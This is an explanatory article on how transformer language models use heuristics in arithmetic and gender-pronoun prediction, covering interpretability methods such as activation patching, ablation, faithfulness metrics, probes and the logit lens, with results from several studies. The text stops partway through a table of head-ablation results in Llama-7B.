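# How transformer language models use heuristics in arithmetic and gender-bias tasks

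## Transformers, heuristics and the two tasks

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a number) that could come next. Training adjusts its parameters, often billions of them, until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. Programmers don't write in procedures for subtraction or for choosing pronouns, so the field of mechanistic interpretability studies the trained network to try to work out which procedures it learned.

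Researchers studying how transformers handle arithmetic and gendered words have found many small components that each respond to one simple pattern and slightly shift the scores of some next tokens. Such a rule is a *heuristic*, meaning that it favours some outputs without solving the task alone. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) use the phrase "bag of heuristics" for a mechanism in which the effects of many separate heuristics, applied in no fixed order, add up to produce the answer. Most of the evidence comes from models with public weights and 1 to 70 billion parameters, answering in a single pass, so the answer must be the next token. A model that writes out its working first can do column subtraction in its output, so findings about the single pass may not apply to it.

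### One prompt through a transformer

A tokenizer splits a prompt such as "226 - 68 =" into tokens before the model processes it. Llama3-8B, the 8-billion-parameter Meta model that Nikankin and colleagues concentrate on, has one token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000, so this prompt becomes four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The model therefore receives 226 as one symbol rather than three digits, and has to produce 158 in one step. School subtraction works digit by digit, and a model that reads single digits might work differently from Llama3-8B.

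An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the *residual stream* at its position, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, write the update as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^{l} + F_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $A_i^l$ is what the attention heads add and $F_i^l$ is what the MLP layer adds. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

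*Attention heads* carry information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, applies a learned transformation to their vectors, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream. Without attention, the vector above "=" would contain no information about 226 or 68. The *MLP layer*, which some papers call the feed-forward layer or FFN, then processes each position separately.

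After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which has one row $u_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. Each product is a *logit*, the score of one possible next token, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too, apart from a normalising step that rescales the whole vector:

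$$\text{logit}(w) = u_w \cdot h_T^{0} + \sum_l u_w \cdot A_T^{l} + \sum_l u_w \cdot F_T^{l}$$

Here $T$ is the last position. We can therefore ask how much one layer added to the logit of 158. The sum shows only direct contributions, but an early layer may matter mainly because it changes the input of a later one.

### Neurons as keys and values

An MLP layer's output splits further, into *neurons*. Each neuron $n$ has two vectors that training has fixed, a key $k_n$ and a value $v_n$. For an input $x$ from the residual stream, and leaving out constant bias terms,

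$$F(x) = \sum_n a_n v_n, \qquad a_n = \sigma(k_n \cdot x)$$

The number $a_n$ is the neuron's activation, which is large when the input aligns with the key. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, classically one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer then adds each value vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) introduced the usual interpretation of this formula, in which the key detects a pattern in the text so far and the value promotes tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

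They tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, small by present standards, trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for shared patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while in the higher layers they concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows. The average of 3.6 suggests that a neuron usually doesn't detect just one thing, and the top 25 passages reveal little about what a neuron does when it is moderately active.

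The evidence for the value half is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the output embedding matrix to see which token it promoted most, then compared that token with the actual next word in the neuron's top passage. In the first ten layers the two almost never matched. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still low. They also found that 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. A layer's output therefore usually combines hundreds of small contributions, which is what makes a bag of heuristics possible.

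Llama models compute the activation slightly differently, by multiplying two learned projections of the input, but the layer's output is still a sum of activations times value vectors (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*). Activations can therefore be negative, which makes a neuron lower the scores of tokens it would otherwise raise. Yu and Ananiadou describe a neuron in layer 20 of Llama-7B whose value vector points towards "herself" and "woman" and away from "himself" and "male". Its activation was 1.09 after "The nurse is a" and −0.03 after "The guard is a".

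The main alternative to studying single neurons is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of directions, each meant to stand for one concept. Ye and colleagues ran neurons and sparse autoencoder features through the same tests and found that they performed similarly. One test trains a small classifier on the activations to predict properties such as sentiment. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the features scored 0.879 and the neurons 0.876. A network with random, untrained weights scored 0.837, so the test does not separate good units from meaningless ones very well. Arithmetic researchers still use the key-value reading as a working assumption, as in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026).

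### A prompt with an answer and a prompt without one

The prompt "226 - 68 =" has one correct continuation, which anyone can check, but "The nurse said that" has no single correct continuation. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave the nurse prompt to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and compared the probabilities of two possible next words. "She" got 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so the model favoured "she" by about 7 to 1 even though "nurse" leaves gender open. The remaining three quarters was spread over other tokens. The researchers measured bias as the ratio of the anti-stereotypical pronoun's probability to the stereotypical one's, here 3.1 / 22.4, or about 0.14, where 1 would mean no preference. After "The man said that", where the noun specifies gender, "he" got 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of 13 to 1.

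Bias in this sense is a preference that the text does not warrant. Most nurses are women, and a program trained to predict text would predict worse if it ignored that fact, so the target ratio of 1 is a choice. Vig and colleagues base it on counterfactual fairness, the principle that a prediction should not change with a sensitive attribute such as gender. Someone who cared only about predictive accuracy would choose a different target. The arithmetic task involves no such choice, because 226 − 68 has only one correct answer. The ratio also compares only two pronouns, a limitation that Vig and colleagues acknowledge and partly address with separate experiments on singular "they".

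Not every gendered prediction is a bias. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, separate *factual gender*, which is part of a word's meaning ("woman", "mother"), from *stereotypical gender*, which a word carries by social expectation ("nurse", "pilot"). After "The king laughed because" the model should favour "he"; after "The salesperson laughed because" it has no grounds to. The pair comes from Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, who also measured how strongly each sort of gender moves a model. They took occupation words that people had scored from −1 (female) to 1 (male), once for factual gender ($x_f$) and once for stereotype ($x_s$), and fitted the line

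$$P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b_0$$

The slopes for stereotype and factual gender were 0.234 and 0.311 in Llama 2 7B, and 0.262 and 0.333 in Llama 3 8B. In both models, a one-unit change in stereotype therefore shifted the pronouns more than three quarters as far as a one-unit change in factual gender. The constant $b_0$ was also positive in both (0.090 and 0.082, respectively), which indicates a lean towards "he" regardless of occupation.

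### Algorithm, memorisation or heuristics

A model could arrive at 158 in several ways. It could run a general *algorithm*, a procedure that takes the same steps for any input, such as column subtraction with borrowing. It could also rely on *memorisation*, recalling the stored case "226 − 68 is 158". A complete table of subtractions with non-negative results for whole numbers up to 1,000 would need about half a million entries.

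Alternatively, the model could combine heuristics. Suppose that one component adds a point to every token from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and another to every number from 100 to 160. Then 158 gets three points, while 148, 151 and 168 get two each. The right answer, 158, scores highest even though none of the components can subtract. The example is invented, but the first rule is modelled on a real neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found in layer 24 of Llama3-8B, which responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180.

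The division is less clear-cut for "The nurse said that". A general rule would use the nurse's gender if the text gives it and otherwise make the pronouns equally likely. Recall would reproduce a sentence from the training data. A heuristic would link "nurse" to "she" wherever "nurse" appears.

The borders are not sharp even in arithmetic, because an algorithm also relies on some memorized facts. To add 42 and 57 by columns, one has to know that 2 + 7 and 4 + 5 both make 9. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, call such facts unit rules and count a model as following a rule if it needs only a finite set of them that a training set of reasonable size can easily cover. This definition depends heavily on what size counts as reasonable, since a table of half a million subtractions is also finite.

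The classic way to distinguish an algorithm, a lookup table and a set of heuristics is to test the model on unseen inputs. An algorithm handles them like any others, and a table has no entry for them. Heuristics work if enough of them extend to the new case, which is likely near familiar examples and doubtful far away. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they held out problems at random, the model got all of them right. When they instead held out one block of 441 neighbouring problems around 50 + 50, accuracy inside the block fell sharply, although more than 95% of all problems remained in training. They conclude that the model reasons from similar cases. Recall of exact sums cannot easily explain the perfect score on the scattered problems, and a general rule for addition cannot explain the drop inside the block, but heuristics tied to ranges of numbers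 would fit both results. However, the experiment varied only the training data, so it cannot show which components of the model were involved, and a model fine-tuned on a single task may differ from one that learned arithmetic from ordinary text.

A single error may not show whether a model subtracts with an algorithm, a lookup table or heuristics. A faulty algorithm should err systematically, as when a pupil forgets to take the borrowed ten off the next column and gets 168 instead of 158. A table with a missing entry should not err in any particular direction, unless it falls back on a neighbouring entry. Heuristics should produce wrong answers that share most properties of the right one, so they could also give 168, which has the correct last digit and is roughly the correct size. Only the pattern over many errors could distinguish heuristics from a faulty algorithm.

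Pronouns allow a cleaner design because the text can establish the correct answer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses short texts that refer to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she". The model must then supply the technician's pronoun, which should be "they". A model that gives "he" has followed the stereotype, and one that gives "she" has repeated the latest pronoun.

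The third prediction is about how removing part of the mechanism affects accuracy. If column subtraction loses its borrowing step, every problem that needs a borrow comes out wrong, while problems that don't, such as 269 − 48, are unaffected. If a table loses one entry, only that answer is lost. If a large bag of heuristics loses one, accuracy should fall only partly on the problems that heuristic applies to, because other heuristics still make the right token more likely. Nikankin and colleagues report a partial drop, about 29 points on average from a starting accuracy of 95%, when they switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type. An algorithm with spare copies of each step would also lose only part of its accuracy, so it matters which problems the model gets wrong as well as how many.

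Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, doubt that the categories are separate and place tasks on a spectrum between verbatim recitation and general reasoning. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, they removed the directions in the MLP weights that the model uses most when it recites memorised passages. This reduced recitation, as intended, but also worsened arithmetic and recall of facts. Logical reasoning held up, as did answering factual questions from a supplied text. They attribute the drop in arithmetic to its dependence on narrow, specialised directions in the weights, whether or not the model has memorised the particular sums. The result is consistent with either a bag of heuristics or a table of stored sums, and Nikankin and colleagues themselves describe their heuristics as memorised rules.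 Researchers disagree about whether enough memorised rules working together amount to an algorithm.

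## How researchers find the components behind an answer

To subtract, the model may need an attention head that brings 226 to the final position, even if that head adds nothing directly to the logit of 158. A list of each layer's direct contribution to that logit would miss the head, so researchers change components while the model is running and measure how the answer changes.

### Direct and indirect effects

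The reasoning behind these experiments comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for finding how a cause produces its effect. In one of Judea Pearl's examples, a drug has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore acts both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues apply this idea to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. An edit to the prompt corresponds to the drug, a neuron or attention head to the aspirin, and the pronoun ratio to the patient's recovery.

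Write $y$ for the ratio of P(he) to P(she). Changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" raises $y$ from about 0.14 to about 13.1, so the total effect, as a proportional change, is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To see how much of this passes through a neuron $z$, the researchers run the model in two mixed conditions. For the direct effect, the model reads "man" while $z$ keeps its value from "nurse". For the indirect effect, the model reads "nurse" while $z$ takes its value from "man":

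$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1\right]$$

The average covers many occupations and sentence templates. If the swap raised the ratio on one prompt from 0.14 to 0.21 (an invented figure), the neuron's indirect effect on that prompt would be 0.5. Later layers combine their inputs nonlinearly, so the effects of separate neurons need not add up to the total of 92.6, and the 0.5 is not a share of it.

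### Activation patching

Activation patching measures an indirect effect for any pair of prompts. Nikankin and colleagues take a prompt such as "226 - 68 =", with answer $r$ = 158, and a random second prompt such as "21 + 17 =", with answer $r'$ = 38. They run the model on the second prompt and store its activations. Then they run the first prompt, overwrite the activation of one component at one position with the stored one, and let the rest of the computation continue from there. If the component carries information that the answer depends on, 158 should lose probability and 38 should gain some. They score the change as

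$$E = \frac{G + D}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')}, \qquad D = \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}$$

where $P$ is the probability before patching and $P^*$ the probability after it. $G$ is the relative gain of the other prompt's answer, and $D$ the relative drop of the original one. Suppose that patching one MLP layer lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05. Then $G$ is 0.04/0.01 = 4 and $D$ is 0.4/0.4 = 1, so $E$ is half of 5, or 2.5. Nikankin and colleagues average this score over prompts, separately for each component.

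In this example, a gain of 4 percentage points counts four times as much as a loss of 40 because the formula uses relative changes. The other prompt's answer usually starts with a probability close to zero, so a tiny shift can produce a high score. The formula comes from *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023), where $r$ and $r'$ are swapped. Stolfo and colleagues also tried differences in log probability, which would weight the two changes above at about 1.6 and 0.7, and reached the same conclusions.

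Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. If both contain a minus sign, a head that copies the minus sign will score zero even if the model's answer depends on it. Stolfo and colleagues therefore choose prompt pairs that differ in specific ways. To find components that handle the operator, they keep the numbers and change the operation, as in the sum and the product of 11 and 7. To separate operands from results, they compare pairs that have different results with pairs that share one, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the operands should matter in both cases, while one that carries the result should lose its effect when the results are equal. However, the two tests' scores are not quite on the same scale. When $r$ and $r'$ are the same number, the two halves of the formula partly cancel, and a fall in that number's probability from 0.8 to 0.4 scores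 only 0.25. The ranking of the layers is therefore better evidence than the size of the drop in scores.

A component with a low score may still matter. If two heads both bring 226 to the final position, overwriting one leaves the other's copy in place, so both may score near zero. Later components can also compensate for the change. Patching several components at once, as Vig and colleagues did with groups of neurons in addition to single ones, catches some of these cases, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. Nikankin and colleagues also keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, which reduces noise but means that their scores provide little information about the model's errors.

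Overwriting a component's output changes what every later component receives. Edge patching is a finer version that overwrites the output for only one chosen later component. This causes fewer side effects but requires many more tests, since even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components.

### Removing a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution without putting in another prompt's answer. The simplest version sets the activation to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that the component may never take. Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 5 on all ordinary text. It carries no information about the prompt, but later layers have always received about five times its value vector and may fail without it. The drop in accuracy would then make an uninformative neuron look important. Adding random noise to the input embeddings can push a model into similarly abnormal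 states, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024).

Mean ablation instead sets the activation to its average over a set of prompts. The neuron stuck at 5 would stay at 5, so ablating it would have no effect. Mean ablation removes the information that varies across the prompts and preserves what is constant, so the choice of prompts matters. Nikankin and colleagues average over all their arithmetic prompts, separately at each position. The information that a number should come next is presumably much the same in all of these prompts, so it survives the ablation. Their method therefore targets the components that select 158 among the numbers, and can miss those that make the model answer with a number at all. Zero ablation would include those components too.

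### Testing a whole circuit

The components with the highest scores make up a candidate circuit, which researchers test by ablating everything else. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains. Nikankin and colleagues measure performance as NL, the logit of the right answer divided by the largest logit of any token, and compute

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

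Here $c$ is the circuit alone, $M$ is the intact model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component mean-ablated. $NL(M)$ is always 1 because the evaluation uses only prompts that the model gets right. If $NL(\emptyset)$ were 0.5 and $NL(c)$ were 0.98 (invented figures), faithfulness would be $(0.98 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.96$.

Nikankin and colleagues report an average of 0.96 for their arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B and conclude that it accounts for 96% of the model's performance. This 96% is not the share of problems the circuit answers correctly. In the invented case above, an $NL(c)$ of 0.98 means that some other token has a higher logit than the correct answer, 158, so the circuit gets the problem wrong. An average of 0.96 could come from mostly correct answers and a few bad failures, or from many narrow misses.

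The formula's result also depends on which components the researchers leave intact. When Naganna and colleagues test a circuit, they ablate only MLP neurons from layer 16 upwards and leave all attention heads and earlier neurons intact. Their baseline, however, ablates all heads and neurons. A circuit with no late neurons might therefore score above zero, and their scores cannot be compared directly with those from a test that also ablates attention heads.

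*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses a formula of the same shape, $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ is the full model's performance on the normal prompt, and $b'$ is the full model's performance on an altered prompt. For gender bias, performance is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", and the altered prompt replaces "nurse" with "man". Suppose the full model's difference is 2 for "nurse" and −3 for "man". A circuit with a difference of 1.5 on the normal prompt would score 4.5/5 = 0.9, but a circuit with no preference between the pronouns would still score 3/5 = 0.6.

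Miller and colleagues tested how much such choices matter on the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers had reported that the circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. Miller and colleagues left the circuit unchanged and varied the test. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised this percentage substantially, to a median well above 100% in the version that best matches the discoverers' hypothesis. Replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of with averages lowered it, as did ablating at every position in the text. Some combinations of these choices gave percentages below 0%.

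A circuit's score also depends on the order of averaging. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, averaging the differences first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Taking each prompt's percentage first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues found that taking percentages first also gave a higher score for the real circuit. On individual prompts, a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, presumably where the full model's logit difference was close to zero. A circuit that matches the model on average may therefore match it poorly on many individual prompts.

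A circuit can score above 100% when it leaves out components that make the right answer less likely. Hanna and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness from completeness, since a circuit can reproduce the model's performance without including every part the model uses. Nikankin and colleagues' measure cannot show that a circuit outscores the full model, because $NL$ reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the right answer has the highest logit.

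Miller and colleagues argue that even a better test cannot settle which circuit is the true one, because the answer depends on the ablation. They show this on tiny transformers into which a compiler has written a known program. One program computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. In this model, a certain connection carries only information about position. Zeroing the connection destroys that information and breaks the program, but replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under the first ablation but not the second, even though the program is known. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on such models, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit assumed the same ablation as the search.

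### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching needs a separate run of the model for each component, and Llama-7B alone has 352,256 MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, which gives the slope of the output measure with respect to every activation. If a component's activation is $a$ on the normal prompt and $a'$ on the altered one, the estimated change in a loss $L$ (a number that rises as performance falls) is distance times slope:

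$$\Delta L \approx (a' - a)^\top \nabla L$$

For a connection between two components, $a$ is the output of the earlier component, and the gradient is taken at the input of the later one. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections the model has.

This is a first-order approximation, accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between $a$ and $a'$. Suppose the loss is flat at 1 while an activation lies between 2 and 4, and climbs steadily to 5 as the activation falls from 2 to 0. At $a$ = 4 the slope is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect, but replacing the 4 with $a'$ = 0 would raise the loss by 4.

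Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with integrated gradients, which average the slope at several points between the two prompts:

$$\Delta L \approx (a' - a)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the normal and altered prompts, so the model runs on blends of the two. They use $m$ = 5. If the activation in the example moved evenly with the blend, the five points would be 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The slope is −2 at the first two points and zero at the rest, so the average is −0.8. Multiplying this by the distance of −4 gives 3.2, which is much closer to the true value of 4.

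On a task where GPT-2 small has to match a verb to its subject, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits from plain attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer had been scored too low. The integrated version avoided this error. Its scores correlated with those of real patching at above 0.8 on every task, but its total error was not consistently smaller, and real patching still gave more faithful circuits on some tasks. Gradient scores are therefore most useful for shortlisting components. Naganna and colleagues pick 2,000 candidate neurons per layer by gradient score, rerank them with exact patching and keep the top 200.

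### Probes and the logit lens

Other methods read an activation without changing anything. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. Nikankin and colleagues train one for each layer and position. Each probe receives the residual stream at that point and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 possible answers. They evaluate the probes on problems not used in training. If probes at the final position can predict 158 after layer 16 but not after layer 10, the answer becomes linearly readable between those layers.

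But a probe can find information that the model does not use. A vector may contain the answer in a direction that no later component uses, or it may contain other properties that happen to predict the answer in the training set. Vig and colleagues turned to causal mediation because a probe only measures correlation. A probe scored highly even on the untrained network that Ye and colleagues tested. It is good practice to compare a probe with such controls and then patch the places where it succeeds.

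The logit lens requires no training. It multiplies an intermediate vector $z$ by the model's own unembedding matrix, as if $z$ were the final vector, and applies the softmax:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U z)$$

The result is a list of the tokens that $z$ promotes. Researchers apply this method to the residual stream after each layer, to the output of a single head, or to a neuron's value vector, as Geva and colleagues did. The method assumes that intermediate vectors use the same directions as the final one. This is often roughly true of the residual stream in late layers but less safe to assume elsewhere, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

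Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, found a failure of this kind in Llama-7B. For the prompt "3+5=", the lens turned an early neuron's value vector into unrelated tokens such as "quarters" and "Constraint". When they multiplied the same vector by the weights of a later attention layer, the lens gave number tokens such as "III". The neuron did carry information about a number, but in a form that the unembedding matrix did not decode directly. Unintelligible tokens are therefore weak evidence that a vector means nothing. Even when the tokens are intelligible, they show only which tokens the vector would favour directly, not whether the answer depends on it.

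### Comparative neuron analysis

Yu and Ananiadou combine an intervention on one component with a cheap score for the neurons behind it. They score a neuron by how much its contribution raises the log probability of the predicted token $w$ at the final position:

$$\text{importance} = \log p(w \mid x + A + a_n v_n) - \log p(w \mid x + A)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream before the layer, $A$ the attention output, and $a_n v_n$ the neuron's activation times its value vector. They compute this score for each neuron in the normal model, then again after zeroing one attention head, and rank the neurons by the difference. For "3+5=", zeroing head 22 of layer 17 cut the importance of one neuron in layer 28 from 0.82 to 0.13 and its activation from 6.21 to 0.95. The logit lens shows that this neuron promotes "8" and "eight", which suggests that the head helps to activate it.

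Yu and Ananiadou checked the ranking with two ablations on one-digit sums and subtractions. Switching off the top 99 neurons reduced accuracy by 100%, while keeping those 99 and switching off all others from layer 17 up reduced it by only 3.9%. When they used only the top ten, switching them off reduced accuracy by 68.4%, and keeping them while switching off the others reduced it by 38.2%. These results support the ranking, but they don't show that one fixed set of 99 neurons handles one-digit arithmetic, because the neurons were selected afresh for every problem, using the predicted answer. The importance score also counts only a neuron's direct contribution, so it misses neurons that work by activating others. The method as a whole finds only what depends on the chosen head, so it can miss other components that matter.

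### Swapping part of a vector

Patching a whole residual stream vector copies everything it contains, but a hypothesis is usually about one piece of information. In an interchange intervention, researchers copy only that piece from a source prompt to a base prompt and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. For example, suppose the base prompt refers to a technician as "they" and the source prompt refers to a technician as "she". If part of the vector stores the technician's pronoun, copying that part from source to base should make the model answer "she".

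The relevant part need not match any single neuron or coordinate. Distributed alignment search, the method that Trinley and colleagues use, therefore learns a rotation $R$ of the residual stream, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big[(1 - M)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + M \odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

$M$ is a mask with 1 for each coordinate to swap and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training adjusts $R$ until the swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. In the original version, researchers choose the number of swapped coordinates by hand. The "boundless" version learns this number during training, starting with a soft mask and gradually sharpening it to zeros and ones. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. Trinley and colleagues compare only three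 pronouns, so random guessing would score about a third.

A high score shows that swapping the subspace can control the output. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on the subspace in ordinary use, because training searched for a subspace with that effect. High scores for two hypotheses also do not prove that there are two mechanisms, because both searches may have found the same directions. Trinley and colleagues checked for this by applying each learned rotation to data designed for the others, and found that two of their three subspaces overlapped.

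### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Sparse autoencoders need no hypothesis about what a direction stands for. They turn a vector $x$ from the model into a long list of feature activations $f$ and rebuild the vector from it:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$, and the second penalises total feature activation, which keeps most features at zero on any input. The list of feature activations $f$ is typically 16 to 128 times as long as $x$. After training, researchers can patch or ablate a feature as they would a neuron, or read its direction with the logit lens.

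Zhang and colleagues list several problems. Many features never activate, and broad features can absorb narrower ones, so a missing feature for a concept does not show that the model lacks the concept. Training also takes a lot of compute because each layer usually needs its own autoencoder. Most importantly, $\hat{x}$ is not exactly $x$, and small errors can accumulate through later layers until the rebuilt activations no longer behave like the originals.

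An attribution graph traces how such features interact on a single prompt. Researchers first build a replacement model, in which sparse features replace some of the original components. They then estimate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer, and draw these influences as connections. The graph can show a chain of intermediate steps that a ranking of single components would miss. However, each graph covers only one prompt. It also describes the replacement model, so researchers still have to intervene in the original model to confirm that a connection exists there.

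## How operands reach the answer position

A model has to produce the answer to "226 - 68 =" at the equals sign, and only attention heads can move information about 226, 68 and the minus sign to that position. Experiments on several models suggest that early MLP layers process each number at its own position, a few attention heads copy the numbers to the equals sign around the middle of the model, and later MLP layers produce the answer there. In principle, a model could instead subtract at an earlier position, such as that of 68, and then move the result.

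### Tracing whole layers

Stolfo and colleagues traced this route mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two solved examples followed by a question such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" They replaced the output of each attention and MLP layer, at each position, with the output from a question about other numbers. The effects were large in the first MLP layer at the operands and, at the last position, in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20. The effect at the operands is unsurprising because only the operands differ between the two prompts.

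They then repeated the test with pairs of questions that have the same result. The attention layers behaved much as before, with layer 13 strongest both times, which suggests that they carry operands. The MLP layers in the second half of the model, measured at the last position, fell from 40.2% to 4.4% of the total effect of all MLP layers across all positions. Some of this fall may come from the scoring formula, which shrinks small effects more than large ones when the two results are equal. But the strongest MLP layers also changed, from layers 19 and 20 to layers 14–18, as expected if layers 19 and 20 add information about the result. In Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat (a LLaMA model fine-tuned on arithmetic), the share fell from 33–43% to 6–8%.

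The late MLP layers seem to do more than output numbers. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt. In Pythia 2.8B, their share on three-number problems rose from 13.5% to 24.7% after fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy to about 40%.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) found a similar division in GPT-NeoX-20B by applying the logit lens after each attention and MLP layer at the last position. The first operand was the top token after at least one attention layer in 49% of additions, and the second operand was in 45%. Neither appeared among the top tokens after any MLP layer. For larger numbers, the correct sum emerged only around layers 35 to 40 of 44. GPT-2 XL, which cannot do simple arithmetic, showed no such division, but the two models differ in too many other ways to conclude that the division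 causes arithmetic ability.

The lens also makes some information seem to arrive later than it does. It shows the plus sign at layer 37, but when Baeumel and colleagues replaced the attention output of layer 14 with the one from a subtraction, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30%. So the operator had affected the last position long before the lens could decode it.

### The circuit in Llama3-8B

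Nikankin and colleagues narrowed the analysis from whole layers to single attention heads. They used 100 prompts per operator to find the circuit in Llama3-8B and another 100 to test it. The circuit keeps all MLP layers but very few of the model's 1,024 heads, and its faithfulness averages 0.96. Six heads are enough for addition (faithfulness 0.97), subtraction (0.98) or division (0.96), while multiplication needs 20 to reach 0.90.

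Three of these heads are used in all four operations, and each attends from the last position to a single token. Head 2 of layer 2 attends to the operator, head 13 of layer 15 to the second operand, and head 21 of layer 16 to the first (layers and heads are numbered from 0). To check whether these heads also carry information from other positions, Nikankin and colleagues cut all earlier attention into the positions the heads read, and the circuit performed as well as before. This suggests that in "226 - 68 =", head 13 of layer 15 delivers only information about 68, and that the subtraction does not happen at the position of 68.

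Before the heads copy a number, the first MLP layer adds information about it. About 1% of this layer's neurons are enough for high faithfulness. One neuron is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. The vector that a head copies can therefore contain the number's approximate size and last digit.

The linear probe results fit this order. The probes could recover the answer accurately only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, the layer at which the first operand also arrives. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the MLPs from layer 16 onwards write the answer, using neurons that respond to simple number patterns.

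### Removing single heads in Llama-7B

Yu and Ananiadou looked for important heads in the older Llama-7B by switching them off one at a time. They tested each of its 1,024 heads on 1,600 two-digit problems. Removing most heads cost at most 2 percentage points of accuracy, and only three cost 10 points or more:

| Head switched off | All problems | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
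|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 96.8% | 94.4% | 56.6% | 51.4% |
| Layer 17, head 22 | 53.4% | 42.9% | 72.3% | 50.5% | 48.2% |
| Layer 15, head 9 | 62.1% | 83.2% | 84.6% | 50.9% | 29.5% |
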